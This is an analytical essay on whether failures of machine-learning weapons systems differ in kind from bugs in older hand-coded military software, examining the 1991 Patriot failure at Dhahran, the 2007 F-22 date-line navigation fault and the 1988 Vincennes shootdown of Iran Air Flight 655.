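# Whether failures of learned systems differ in kind from bugs in older weapons software

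## What would make one failure different in kind from another?

Software has helped steer, aim and fire weapons for decades, and several well-known military accidents involve it. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991, and F-22 fighters lost navigation while crossing the International Date Line in 2007. People wrote the decision rules in those systems line by line. Many newer military systems use machine learning, in which a training procedure sets the rules by fitting numbers to data.

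Some analysts hold that machine learning brings a category of failure that older software did not have. Others answer that a learned system is still software and will mostly fail in the ways military software has failed before. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), leans towards the second view, though he grants that AI will add risks of its own. Analysts disagree partly because they mean different things by "failure", "bug" and "new".

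### One job, built two ways

Suppose the task is to decide from a radar track whether an aircraft is military or civil. A track is the series of positions that a radar records for one moving object, and a computer can work out speed and altitude from it. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) notes that radar engineers have long sorted aircraft by features like these.

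In hand-coded software, a programmer writes the rule. A rule with invented numbers might label a track military if it is faster than 500 knots and lower than 10,000 feet, and civil otherwise. Anyone who reads code can see the thresholds and work out by hand how the rule would label a track at 510 knots and 9,000 feet.

In a learned system nobody writes that line. Engineers collect past tracks, attach the right answer to each (1 for military, 0 for civil), and run a training procedure that looks for numbers, called weights, that reproduce the answers. A very small version has three of them, w₁, w₂ and b, and computes

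p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s + w₂a + b))

Here s is speed and a is altitude, both rescaled to small numbers, and p is a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the track is military. Training starts with arbitrary weights and runs through the examples. After each one, it compares p with the correct answer y and adjusts the weights slightly. The weight on speed becomes w₁ − η(p − y)s, where η is a small step size. Suppose an airliner (y = 0) with a rescaled speed of 1.2 gets a score of 0.9, and η is 0.1. The weight on speed drops by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.2, or 0.108, so fast tracks in general score a little lower. After many corrections, the engineers freeze the weights and install the result.

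A system this small is easy to understand. With a cut-off at 0.5, the border between military and civil runs where w₁s + w₂a + b = 0, and an engineer could print that equation and retype it as an if-statement. Large networks have many layers and may have billions of weights, and there is no such simple equation to print. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) places the logic of an ordinary program in its branches and that of a network in its weights. Still, some of what people attribute to learning comes from the size of the network.

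Some difficulties also come from the task itself, whether a programmer writes the rule or a system learns it. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes classifiers trained on features including velocity, acceleration, altitude and radar cross-section (how strongly an object reflects radar). They did poorly on bombers and civilian airliners because the two move and reflect radar in similar ways. A programmer choosing thresholds for the same measurements would face the same overlap.

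### Faults, failures and the operating envelope

In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that fit both systems. A failure is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the defect behind it, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. A bug is a fault in code. If the programmer types 50,000 feet where the rule should have 10,000, the fault is there from the first day. The failure comes later, perhaps when an airliner with a strong tailwind passes 500 knots at 35,000 feet and the screen labels it military. (Usage varies a little. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a standard vocabulary in which "error" also covers the human slip that puts a fault into the software.)

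Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that software can meet its specification and still fail because the specification did not describe what the users needed, which is a requirement flaw. Even with the correct figure of 10,000 feet and no bug in the code, the radar rule will label a bomber civil if it cruises high and at airliner speed, because the requested rule was wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also counts a mistake in specification as a fault, alongside mistakes in design and implementation.

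These terms are somewhat harder to apply to learned systems. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a bug as a difference between the software's required and actual behavior, and applies that definition to learned components. But according to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because a statistical model cannot guarantee a correct answer every time. When a network classifies one airliner as military, the training code and labels may be correct, and the weights about as good as that code and those labels allow. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such an error involves a fault and, if so, where the fault is.

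The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. For the radar classifier, it would cover the kinds of aircraft, the airspace, the weather and the amount of jamming. Safety engineering relies heavily on the envelope. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety engineering methods work when a system runs in conditions like those its designers considered. For a learned component, the National Academies equate the envelope with whatever the training data cover. An engineer can write "up to 60,000 feet" into the specification of either system, but for the learned one, someone has to check separately whether the training tracks cover that whole range.

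A system can fail even when nothing in it is broken. The National Academies cite ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their capabilities. This approach addresses autonomous systems, so it is weak evidence that older weapons software had the same problem.

### The artefact and the accident

People on both sides often conflate two claims. The first is that a learned system differs from hand-coded software in how engineers make it, where its rules are stored and whether anyone can read them. The second is that learned systems will kill the wrong people in ways that earlier software did not, and that the old precautions will not prevent these accidents.

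A learned system can differ in kind from older software without causing a different kind of accident. An operator with a few seconds to decide might see an airliner's track labelled "military", trust the label and fire. If a neural network replaced the threshold rule that produced the label, the software would be completely different, but the accident might still involve the same wrong label, very little time and no second source to check against. A second sensor or a longer decision time would have helped in both cases.

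Khlaaf makes the general point that the relationship between individual failures and accidents is not obvious and may be hard to determine. The National Academies stress that a learned algorithm is only one component of a larger system. The rest of that system can catch the algorithm's mistakes or make them worse. Ding distinguishes a narrow sense of software failure, in which code misses its performance requirements, from a broad sense that also includes software that works as coded but contributes to an accident. In the broad sense, an accident may originate in how a military bought and designed the system.

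Conversely, ordinary code could produce accidents that nobody has seen before if it were used for a new task or copied into thousands of weapons.

The claim that learned software differs in kind from older software needs different evidence from the claim that its accidents do. Comparing the software bears on the first claim. The second needs investigations of actual accidents, or at least realistic trials with crews, because a network that no one can read may still have familiar kinds of accidents.

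### Five tests

Five questions make the dispute easier to test against the evidence. An investigator can ask each one about both hand-coded and learned systems.

1. Is there a stated requirement that the behaviour violates? A military buyer needs one in order to reject a weapon or make the contractor fix it. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, explain that traditional methods check software against a specification of how it should behave, whereas the specification of a learned system is implicit in the choice of data and training objective. They ask: "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" A buyer can of course demand that the classifier get 97 tracks in 100 right. That is a stated requirement, but a single misread airliner does not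 violate it. A buyer can also set outer bounds and accept any learned behaviour inside them, although Kroll and Berzins warn that such guarantees rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate.

2. Can investigators locate the cause? After a wrong shot, commanders have to decide whether to withdraw one battery or every battery that runs the same software. With the threshold rule, an investigator follows the branch that the track took. With a network, the fault may lie in the program code, in the software framework underneath it or in the data, to take the three sources that *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* lists. Printing out the arithmetic that led to a score of 0.9 is easy in principle and doesn't settle much. A located cause has to tell engineers what to change. The National Academies include tracing an output error back to the relevant training data, or to a departure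 from the envelope, among the abilities that research still has to improve.

3. Can anyone know the conditions of failure before use? A commander who knows them can keep the system out of them. Kroll and Berzins point out that a classifier with a fixed number of categories may meet an object that belongs to none of them, and must then fail unless its designers provided for "none of the above". This holds for the if-statement as well, which has to label a weather balloon military or civil. For learned components the National Academies add a further worry: their validity depends on the training data varying in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

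4. Can engineers repair it without unknown side effects? Units in the field need fixes quickly, and a fix that breaks something else may go unnoticed until combat. If the programmer raises the speed threshold from 500 to 550 knots, only low tracks between those speeds change their label, and the programmer can say so in advance. The correction of 0.108 in the small learned classifier shifted the score of every moving track. With three weights an engineer can still calculate which labels flip, and the question is what happens with millions of weights, or for that matter with millions of lines of interacting code. Kroll and Berzins complicate the comparison: where a rule-based design embodies a wrong picture of the world, putting it right means modifying the system itself, which can make a problem harder to correct once someone finds it.

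5. Does the failure show itself when it happens? A crew can take over only if something prompts them to. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, in which the system detects the loss of service and gives a warning, from unsignalled ones, and note that the warning mechanism can itself stay silent or raise a false alarm. The threshold rule gives no warning when it mislabels an airliner. A network's score might serve as one if a score of 0.6 really did mean six chances in ten. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* the researchers added joint categories for types that resemble each other, which lets the system record doubt between them. That helps with look-alikes the designers foresaw, and probably much less with an aircraft absent from the training data.

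Requirements, causes, conditions and repairs mostly concern the artefact. Whether a crew notices a failure in time also depends on the display, their training and how many seconds they have, so that question is partly about the accident.

### Kind and degree

A test shows a difference in kind if one class of system can pass it and the other cannot, even with unlimited time, money, staff and computing power. If both can pass but need different amounts of these resources, the difference is one of degree.

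Engineers already use one distinction that meets the stricter standard, between worn hardware and faulty software. Khlaaf describes hardware failures as random failures of parts, at rates engineers can measure, and software failures as systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design or something like it. Replacing a worn-out component with a new one of the same type fixes the problem, but reinstalling a faulty program brings back the fault, whatever the budget. A network with frozen weights falls on the software side, since another copy has the same weights. Khlaaf thinks hardware methods suit learned systems even less than they suit ordinary software, because of the models' scale, complexity and non-deterministic behaviour.

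Finding a wrong threshold might take an afternoon in two hundred lines of code and a year in two million, but that is a difference of degree.

The fact that nobody has yet managed something does not show that it is impossible. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that neither data-driven nor rule-driven systems had a complete assurance story, meaning the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. They were describing the state of the art, which leaves open whether either class could have one. A test that both classes must fail does not separate them, however alarming the failure. The systems compared must also do the same job. Comparing a three-weight classifier with a warship's whole combat system, or a giant network with a ten-line rule, would mostly measure size.

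A large enough difference of degree can be reason to keep a weapon out of service, because no armed force can put unlimited effort into tracing failures. If tracing a bad label takes a week in one system and thirty years in another, it probably won't help an investigator to know that the difference is only one of degree. But the distinction still affects what a military should do. It can address a difference of degree by paying for more testing, better tools and more engineers. If the difference is one in kind, such spending won't close the gap, and the military can only limit where the system operates and what it may decide.

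## What went wrong at Dhahran in 1991 and on the F-22 flight in 2007?

People often cite the Patriot failure at Dhahran and the F-22 flight across the date line as plain bugs, in which a programmer's small mistake stopped a weapon from working. That is roughly right, but the evidence is much stronger for the Patriot. Staff of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, examined the Patriot code and checked the arithmetic. The public evidence on the F-22s consists of a few short Air Force statements, a retired general's television interview and an unauthenticated memo.

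### How the battery lost the Scud

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit protecting the area, never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes this to the battery's weapons control computer, which had been running for over 100 hours and by then was searching the wrong part of the sky.

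A Patriot radar first searches with its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer calculates where that object should appear next and marks out an area there called the range gate. The system then processes only radar returns from inside the gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile.

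The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second shifts the gate by about 168 metres.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, reaching 36,000 after an hour and 3.6 million after 100 hours. The computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, a number that binary cannot represent exactly. Binary fractions are sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and one tenth is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and onwards without end, just as one third never ends in decimals. The Patriot's registers, which held the numbers used in its arithmetic, had 24 bits, so the computer cut the series short and stored a number slightly smaller than 0.1.

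GAO mentions the 24 bits but not the stored number. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, worked it out from the size of the time errors. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is short by about 0.000000095. The rest is multiplication:

0.0000000954 s per tick × 3,600,000 ticks ≈ 0.34 s

GAO's table gives the time error and the resulting shift of the range gate. The last column below shows the shift recalculated for a target travelling at 3,750 miles an hour, rounded to the nearest 5 metres.

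| Hours running | Time error (s) | Shift according to GAO (m) | Shift at 3,750 mph (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 275 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 415 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The two columns of metres do not agree. GAO's shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, or nearly 4,500 miles an hour, and GAO does not explain why it used a higher speed in the table than in its text. Many retellings repeat the 687 metres without mentioning the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because the limit was a proportion of the gate. Army officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, and Israeli measurements showed a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours. The shift is proportional to running time, so it reaches 50 percent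 at 20 hours and 250 percent at 100.

### Why the errors stopped cancelling

Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so how long the computer has been on should not matter. If both clock readings are too low by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For two pulses a second apart, that error would move the gate by less than two millimetres, however long the battery had been running.

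Skeel inquired further and learned that the cause was an incomplete repair. Programmers had written the software in assembly language about twenty years earlier, for slower targets. When the Army took the Patriot to the Gulf, it modified the program several times to cope with ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed the subroutine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer sometimes subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way.

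Suppose one pulse arrives at exactly 100 hours and the next a second later. The old conversion gives 359,999.657 seconds for the first pulse, and the new one gives 360,001.000 seconds for the second. The computer subtracts and gets 1.343 seconds instead of 1, so it predicts that the Scud will be more than half a kilometre beyond its real position.

If Skeel is right, the crude value of 0.1 did very little harm for years, until an incomplete improvement to the program made it dangerous. The battery could have tracked the Scud if the program had used either the old conversion or the new one throughout. Skeel's account is probably correct, because the rounding error by itself would have cancelled, so the drift that the Israelis measured needs some explanation of this sort. However, his article is only a page long and does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention the subroutine.

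Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, reached a different list of faults from GAO's text. He asked of each design choice whether the failure would still have happened if that choice had been different and everything else as similar as possible. Had the software stored the time in a suitable format, the calculation would have been right. It would also have been right with the crude format, if the designers had measured time from something recent, such as the start of the current radar scan. Either change would have been enough, and Ladkin found nothing in the causal analysis that would rank one fault above the other. (He writes of a misaimed interceptor, although Alpha Battery did not engage the Scud at all. The argument survives this.)

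At least three things could be called the bug at Dhahran: the rounded fraction, the choice of clock and the missing calls to the subroutine. Investigators can disagree about which to blame, but each can be traced to a specific place in the program that an engineer could change.

### Two weeks of warning

The Army built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Units were supposed to operate for a few hours at one site and then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, they stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. Alpha Battery was running longer and facing faster targets than the system was designed for.

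On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data about the 20 percent shift. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February in a new software version. GAO found that they never used the Israeli figures to calculate how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking, although the calculation is short (8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours).

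On 21 February the office sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but it did not specify how long was very long. Officials told GAO they had thought more detail unnecessary because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The Seattle Times, reporting on internal Army papers that the Associated Press had obtained, wrote that operators received no alert. GAO's account is later and more specific, and people may not have regarded a message without a specific run time as an alert.

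According to the Army papers, the tape with the correction reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO reports that it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the Scud landed, because air and ground transport took time to arrange in wartime.

A much quicker remedy was to turn the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Doing this every 8 hours would have taken Alpha Battery less than five minutes a day and kept the shift at 20 percent or below. Each of the six new software versions the Army installed during the conflict put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. Crews usually did shut the computers down briefly after several hours, according to The Seattle Times, but nobody had told them that this affected tracking.

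The Army learned about the drift from Israel because Israeli commanders ran data recorders on their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders left their portable ones off. They believed the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown, although a shutdown and restart would have reset the clock.

### How certain is the diagnosis?

There is no recording from Alpha Battery, so every account of the night is a reconstruction. The Army's investigators concluded that nobody would ever know the exact reason for certain, but they called the software fault the most likely one. GAO stated the cause more firmly. Its staff studied the computer's architecture, the assembly-language programs for tracking and engagement, and the machine instructions that produced the inaccuracy, and they repeated the key calculations for the corrected version. Their work establishes that the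 fault existed and that after 100 hours it was large enough to make the battery miss a Scud.

Earlier, a retired Army officer who had worked on the Patriot gave a different explanation. He blamed a Scud that flew faster than normal and exceeded limits in the targeting calculation. This account is second-hand, from *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a message to an internet discussion group summarising an Aviation Week article from that June, and GAO's audit supersedes it. The officer also said that tests had not managed to recreate the failure. A short test might well have missed the drift, which shows up only after hours of running.

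It is also uncertain whether a working range gate would have saved anyone. The Army's project manager claimed success against 70 percent of the Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (April 1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. GAO's second *Operation Desert Storm* report (September 1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence for another 16 percent. The Army had not collected the data needed to settle the question.

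An academic who had studied 140 television videos argued that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads, but experts told GAO (1992) that such footage was too poor to show hits and misses reliably. The dispute continued through the decade, and *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed it in nearly sixty pages. The software fault explains why Alpha Battery did not try to intercept the Scud, but on these figures an attempt may have had poor odds of success.

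### What the Air Force confirmed about the F-22s

In February 2007 the Air Force sent F-22 Raptors, then its newest fighters, on their first overseas deployment. They flew from Virginia to Hawaii and then set off for Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. Cole (2007), in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back*, reported the official account that a navigation software problem came to light on the way and all the aircraft returned safely to Hawaii. The general in command called it "a minor issue". When FlightGlobal asked about a rumoured connection with the International Date Line, the Air Force repeated that the navigation system had had a software problem and declined to say more, citing operational security.

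In the following weeks, the Air Force told The Honolulu Advertiser that one pilot had contacted Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, during the flight, and that several had tried to restart their systems without success (*Raptor glitches being fixed*, 2007). Engineers found the problem within hours and corrected the aircraft within days. Ten Raptors landed on Okinawa about a week after the failed attempt, according to a report by Johnson for Kadena's public affairs office (*Raptors arrive at Kadena*, 2007).

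Press accounts disagree about whether six or twelve aircraft were involved, mostly because they count different things. Twelve had left Virginia, according to DeMayo (2007), in *Raptors released for first real-world deployment*. In Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, a spokesman for the Air Force's Air Combat Command gave the clearest figures, saying that a dozen aircraft were on their way and the navigation systems of six malfunctioned. The number in the air is less clear, since Stars and Stripes' *Glitch further delays arrival of F-22A Raptors to Kadena* (2007) reports that nine took off. Sources also differ on whether the failure happened on 10 or 11 February, probably because Saturday the 10th in Hawaii was already Sunday the 11th on Okinawa, across the date line.

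The dramatic version of the story comes largely from Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general who commented for CNN. *That Deaf, Dumb, and Blind Jet* (2007) reproduces the transcript, in which he said that the F-22s lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications at the date line and had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii. He attributed this to an error in a couple of lines of code, but did not say how he knew. The Air Force later confirmed some of the account, including the failed restarts and the help from the tankers.

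### Was it the date line?

The Air Force has not published a cause that would settle this. Two months after the flight, Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) noted that neither the Air Force nor Lockheed had explained the failure. Lockheed did dispute the popular explanation, saying the timing was a coincidence, according to an Orlando Sentinel article by Burnett and Cobbs that is reprinted in the blog post *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (2007).

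Journalists offered two possible explanations. Time suggested that the change of date caused the failure, because satellite navigation relies on precise times and dates. That seems unlikely, since GPS satellites broadcast a single time worldwide, which does not jump at the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* cautiously attributed the problem to the change of longitude, where it "seems to have arisen".

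Longitude could cause trouble because many programs store west as negative and east as positive. An aircraft flying west from Hawaii goes from −179.9 degrees to +179.9 degrees. A program that subtracts one number from the other gets a change of 359.8 degrees instead of 0.2. A program that averages them gets 0, the longitude of Greenwich. Programmers can prevent both mistakes with a line or two of code. It is not publicly known whether the F-22's software contained anything like this.

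The most detailed evidence for the longitude explanation is a purported Air Force memo dated 12 February 2007. DingerX, in *F-22 Navigation Glitch*, posted a copy online and described it only as a document making the rounds. According to the memo:

- Six aircraft lost both of their navigation units as they crossed the date line, about four hours into the flight. They also lost all heading and attitude references, and the radar failed.
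- A pair of F-22s about an hour behind never crossed the line. The flight leader ordered them back as well.
- Restarting the electronics did not help, even after the six had crossed back. The faults cleared when the crews shut the aircraft down completely on the ground.
- Two laboratories reproduced the failure and traced it to the navigation unit's software at the change between east and west longitude. Most earlier laboratory tests had used simulated inputs in place of the real unit, and those had found nothing wrong.

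A second copy of the memo, which lacks the paragraphs about the cause, appeared on a forum for private pilots under the title *Why we have backups*. Several of the memo's details check out. It attributes the fix to "NG", and a Northrop Grumman announcement on DefenceTalk confirms that the company supplied the navigation units. The officer it names as flight leader did command the squadron. Coordinates also reported that an Air Force test squadron simulated flights over both poles and across the 180-degree meridian during trials of an upgraded unit that began in June 2008. None of this authenticates the memo, and testers might include the date line in any thorough trial. The longitude explanation is the best available, but it remains an inference.

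### Common-cause failure

The cause may be uncertain, but six aircraft had the same failure on the same flight. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many units fail at once because they share a fault.

A software fault shared by every unit defeats the usual reason for carrying spares. Suppose navigation units break down independently, each on one flight in 1,000. An aircraft with two units then loses both on one flight in a million. For six aircraft with two units each, the chance of losing all twelve on the same flight is 1 in 10³⁶, which is effectively never. But if every unit runs the same program, and the program fails at a certain place on the map, all of them fail whenever the formation goes there. Spares running the same software add almost no protection against such a fault.

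This follows because software faults are systematic, the property Khlaaf uses to distinguish them from worn-out parts. The Air Force evidently expected the fault to be in every Raptor, since its spokesman told Computerwoche that the service applied the correction to the whole fleet of 87.

Equipment that did not share the fault helped the pilots. They had tankers to follow and, if the memo is genuine, a backup radio and working airspeed and altitude indicators. The weather was also good. Shepperd thought they could have been in serious trouble if the weather had been bad or if they had lost the tankers.

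Patriot batteries running the same software also shared a fault, but they did not all fail together because the fault depended on how long each battery had been running. A battery that had restarted three hours earlier could track a Scud that Alpha Battery could not. The F-22s all met the triggering condition within minutes of each other because they were flying together. Shared code makes a common-cause failure possible, but one happens only if the copies meet the triggering condition at the same time. Both cases involved hand-coded software, but any system that an armed force copies exactly, learned or not, carries the same risk.

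### The two cases on the five tests

| Test | Patriot at Dhahran | F-22 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Did it violate a stated requirement? | Partly | Almost certainly |
| Could investigators locate the cause? | Yes, in the code | Yes, according to the Air Force |
| Could anyone know the conditions beforehand? | Yes, by arithmetic | Probably |
| Could engineers repair it without side effects? | Eventually | Apparently |
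| Did the failure show itself? | No | Immediately |

The Patriot gets only "partly" on requirements because its designers had never planned for a battery to run for 100 hours against Scuds. Ladkin points out that GAO does not say whether the written requirements set a limit on running time. If they covered only a few hours of operation, the failure was partly a requirement flaw, and a contractor could have argued that the software did what the Army had ordered. But mixing two conversions of the same clock is a coding fault under any specification. The F-22 case is clearer. Its requirements are not public, but they very probably included navigating west of Hawaii, since the aircraft is a long-range fighter.

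Both failures could be traced to their causes. GAO, an outside body, checked the explanation of the Patriot failure down to individual instructions. The public has only the Air Force's statement that engineers found the F-22 problem within hours, though the speed of the fix makes that believable.

Because the software in both systems was hand-coded, the conditions that made it fail could have been known in advance, but nobody identified them. Anyone who had the stored value of 0.1 and knew how the program used it could have calculated the Patriot's 20-hour limit by hand before the war, yet nobody completed the calculation even after the Israeli data arrived. The F-22's failure was harder to predict from outside, though the people who planned the flight knew its route to Okinawa. Thomas Christie, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that thoroughly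 testing everything in such complex software is almost impossible.

The repairs are the part of the Dhahran case that least fits the simple picture of a bug. GAO checked the final correction and found that it compensated for long running times, and the Army then ran an endurance test to look for similar problems. But according to Skeel, an earlier repair had created the failure, because programmers improved the clock in some places and missed others. They could read every line they were changing. The F-22 patch seems to have gone better. The Air Force flight-tested it, the aircraft completed their journey, and reports from the time mentioned no side effects.

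The two cases differ most in how visible the failure was. The F-22 pilots knew at once that something was wrong and could turn back, but Alpha Battery's equipment gave no warning. The Seattle Times reported that Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker and could see the Scud coming within about 20 miles of Dhahran air base, while Alpha's radar failed to track it. He learned from a telephone call that it had landed. In 2003, Patriots fired on friendly aircraft, which was the opposite kind of error.

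## Was software to blame for the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns?

A software fault kept a Patriot battery from firing at Dhahran, but in the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns American crews fired when they should not have. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and Patriot batteries killed two British airmen and an American pilot in 2003. Software's role in these deaths is less clear. The computers on Vincennes tracked the airliner's altitude correctly throughout, but the crew misreported it. The Patriot's computers mistook aircraft for missiles, but testers had already found that this could happen.

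### The last minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a radar to the computers and consoles the crew uses to track aircraft and launch missiles. At 06:47 GMT the radar picked up an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both military and civil flights. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its regular route to Dubai, running 27 minutes late. Two of the ship's missiles hit it within eight minutes of its detection.

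Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position second by second and let analysts reconstruct every button press by the operators.

The crew's first mistake was to identify the Airbus as an F-14 fighter. A warship sends out a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The Airbus replied in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. About three minutes after take-off, an operator saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that this reply came from somewhere else. The operator's equipment received replies from one area at a time, and that area did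 not follow the aircraft he had selected. He kept the Airbus selected for almost 90 seconds while the equipment was still set to receive replies from near the runway at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The main Aegis record contained no Mode II code for the Airbus.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The Airbus climbed all the way, and the tapes recorded the climb, but several crew members remembered it descending. The table compares the recorded altitude with what they recalled at about the same distance.

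| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude recalled by crew members (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 to 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 to 11,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 to 10,000 |

The recollections come from interviews after the event, and some may have the timing wrong. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. The investigators matched this to the Airbus 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when it was falling into the sea.

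As the aircraft approached, one operator called out its range and a falling altitude on an internal voice circuit whenever there was a break in the talk. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air defence believed him and passed the warning on, although the console in front of the officer would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

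Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. An unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at Rogers, did not answer warnings, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet as well as from 7,000. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

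Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But he also recommended design changes. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude as it changed, and Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding this. He also wanted the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested labelling aircraft "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The inquiry therefore found that the code worked but faulted what the Navy had specified, which points to a requirement flaw.

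The record of button presses also suggests that the consoles were hard to use under pressure. To release the missiles, the ship's air-warfare coordinator had to choose a weapon. He pressed the wrong buttons several times, and each time the console displayed "SELECT WEAPON" again. Meanwhile, another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times, but it had no effect because the coordinator had not finished his part. The delay did not save the airliner, because the coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

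### Why did the crew report a descent?

Two Navy medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack may unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. This could explain why nobody checked the reports, but not where the particular numbers came from.

The U.S. Department of Defense report raises a simpler possibility, that the operator confused range with altitude. He reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet for every mile, and he remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The Airbus was actually at almost 13,000 feet. Reading miles of range as thousands of feet of altitude would explain both of his errors.

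A more elaborate explanation involves the numbers that ships use to share tracks. The investigators' own timeline supports the first four steps:

1. At 06:47 Vincennes labelled the Airbus track 4474 and reported it to other ships over a data link.
2. A minute later the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis recognised that the two reports matched, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
3. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link. It carried a list of tracks from ships farther east, where 4474 meant an American naval aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.
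4. At 06:52 someone at one console on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The reading was 11,900 feet and 448 knots, at a range of 110 miles.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives an account based largely on interviews with Rogers. In this account, Rogers asked what track 4474 was doing because he remembered the old number. An operator typed it in and read out the details of an A-6 attack aircraft that was descending and accelerating. Aegis did not alert crews when it changed a track number.

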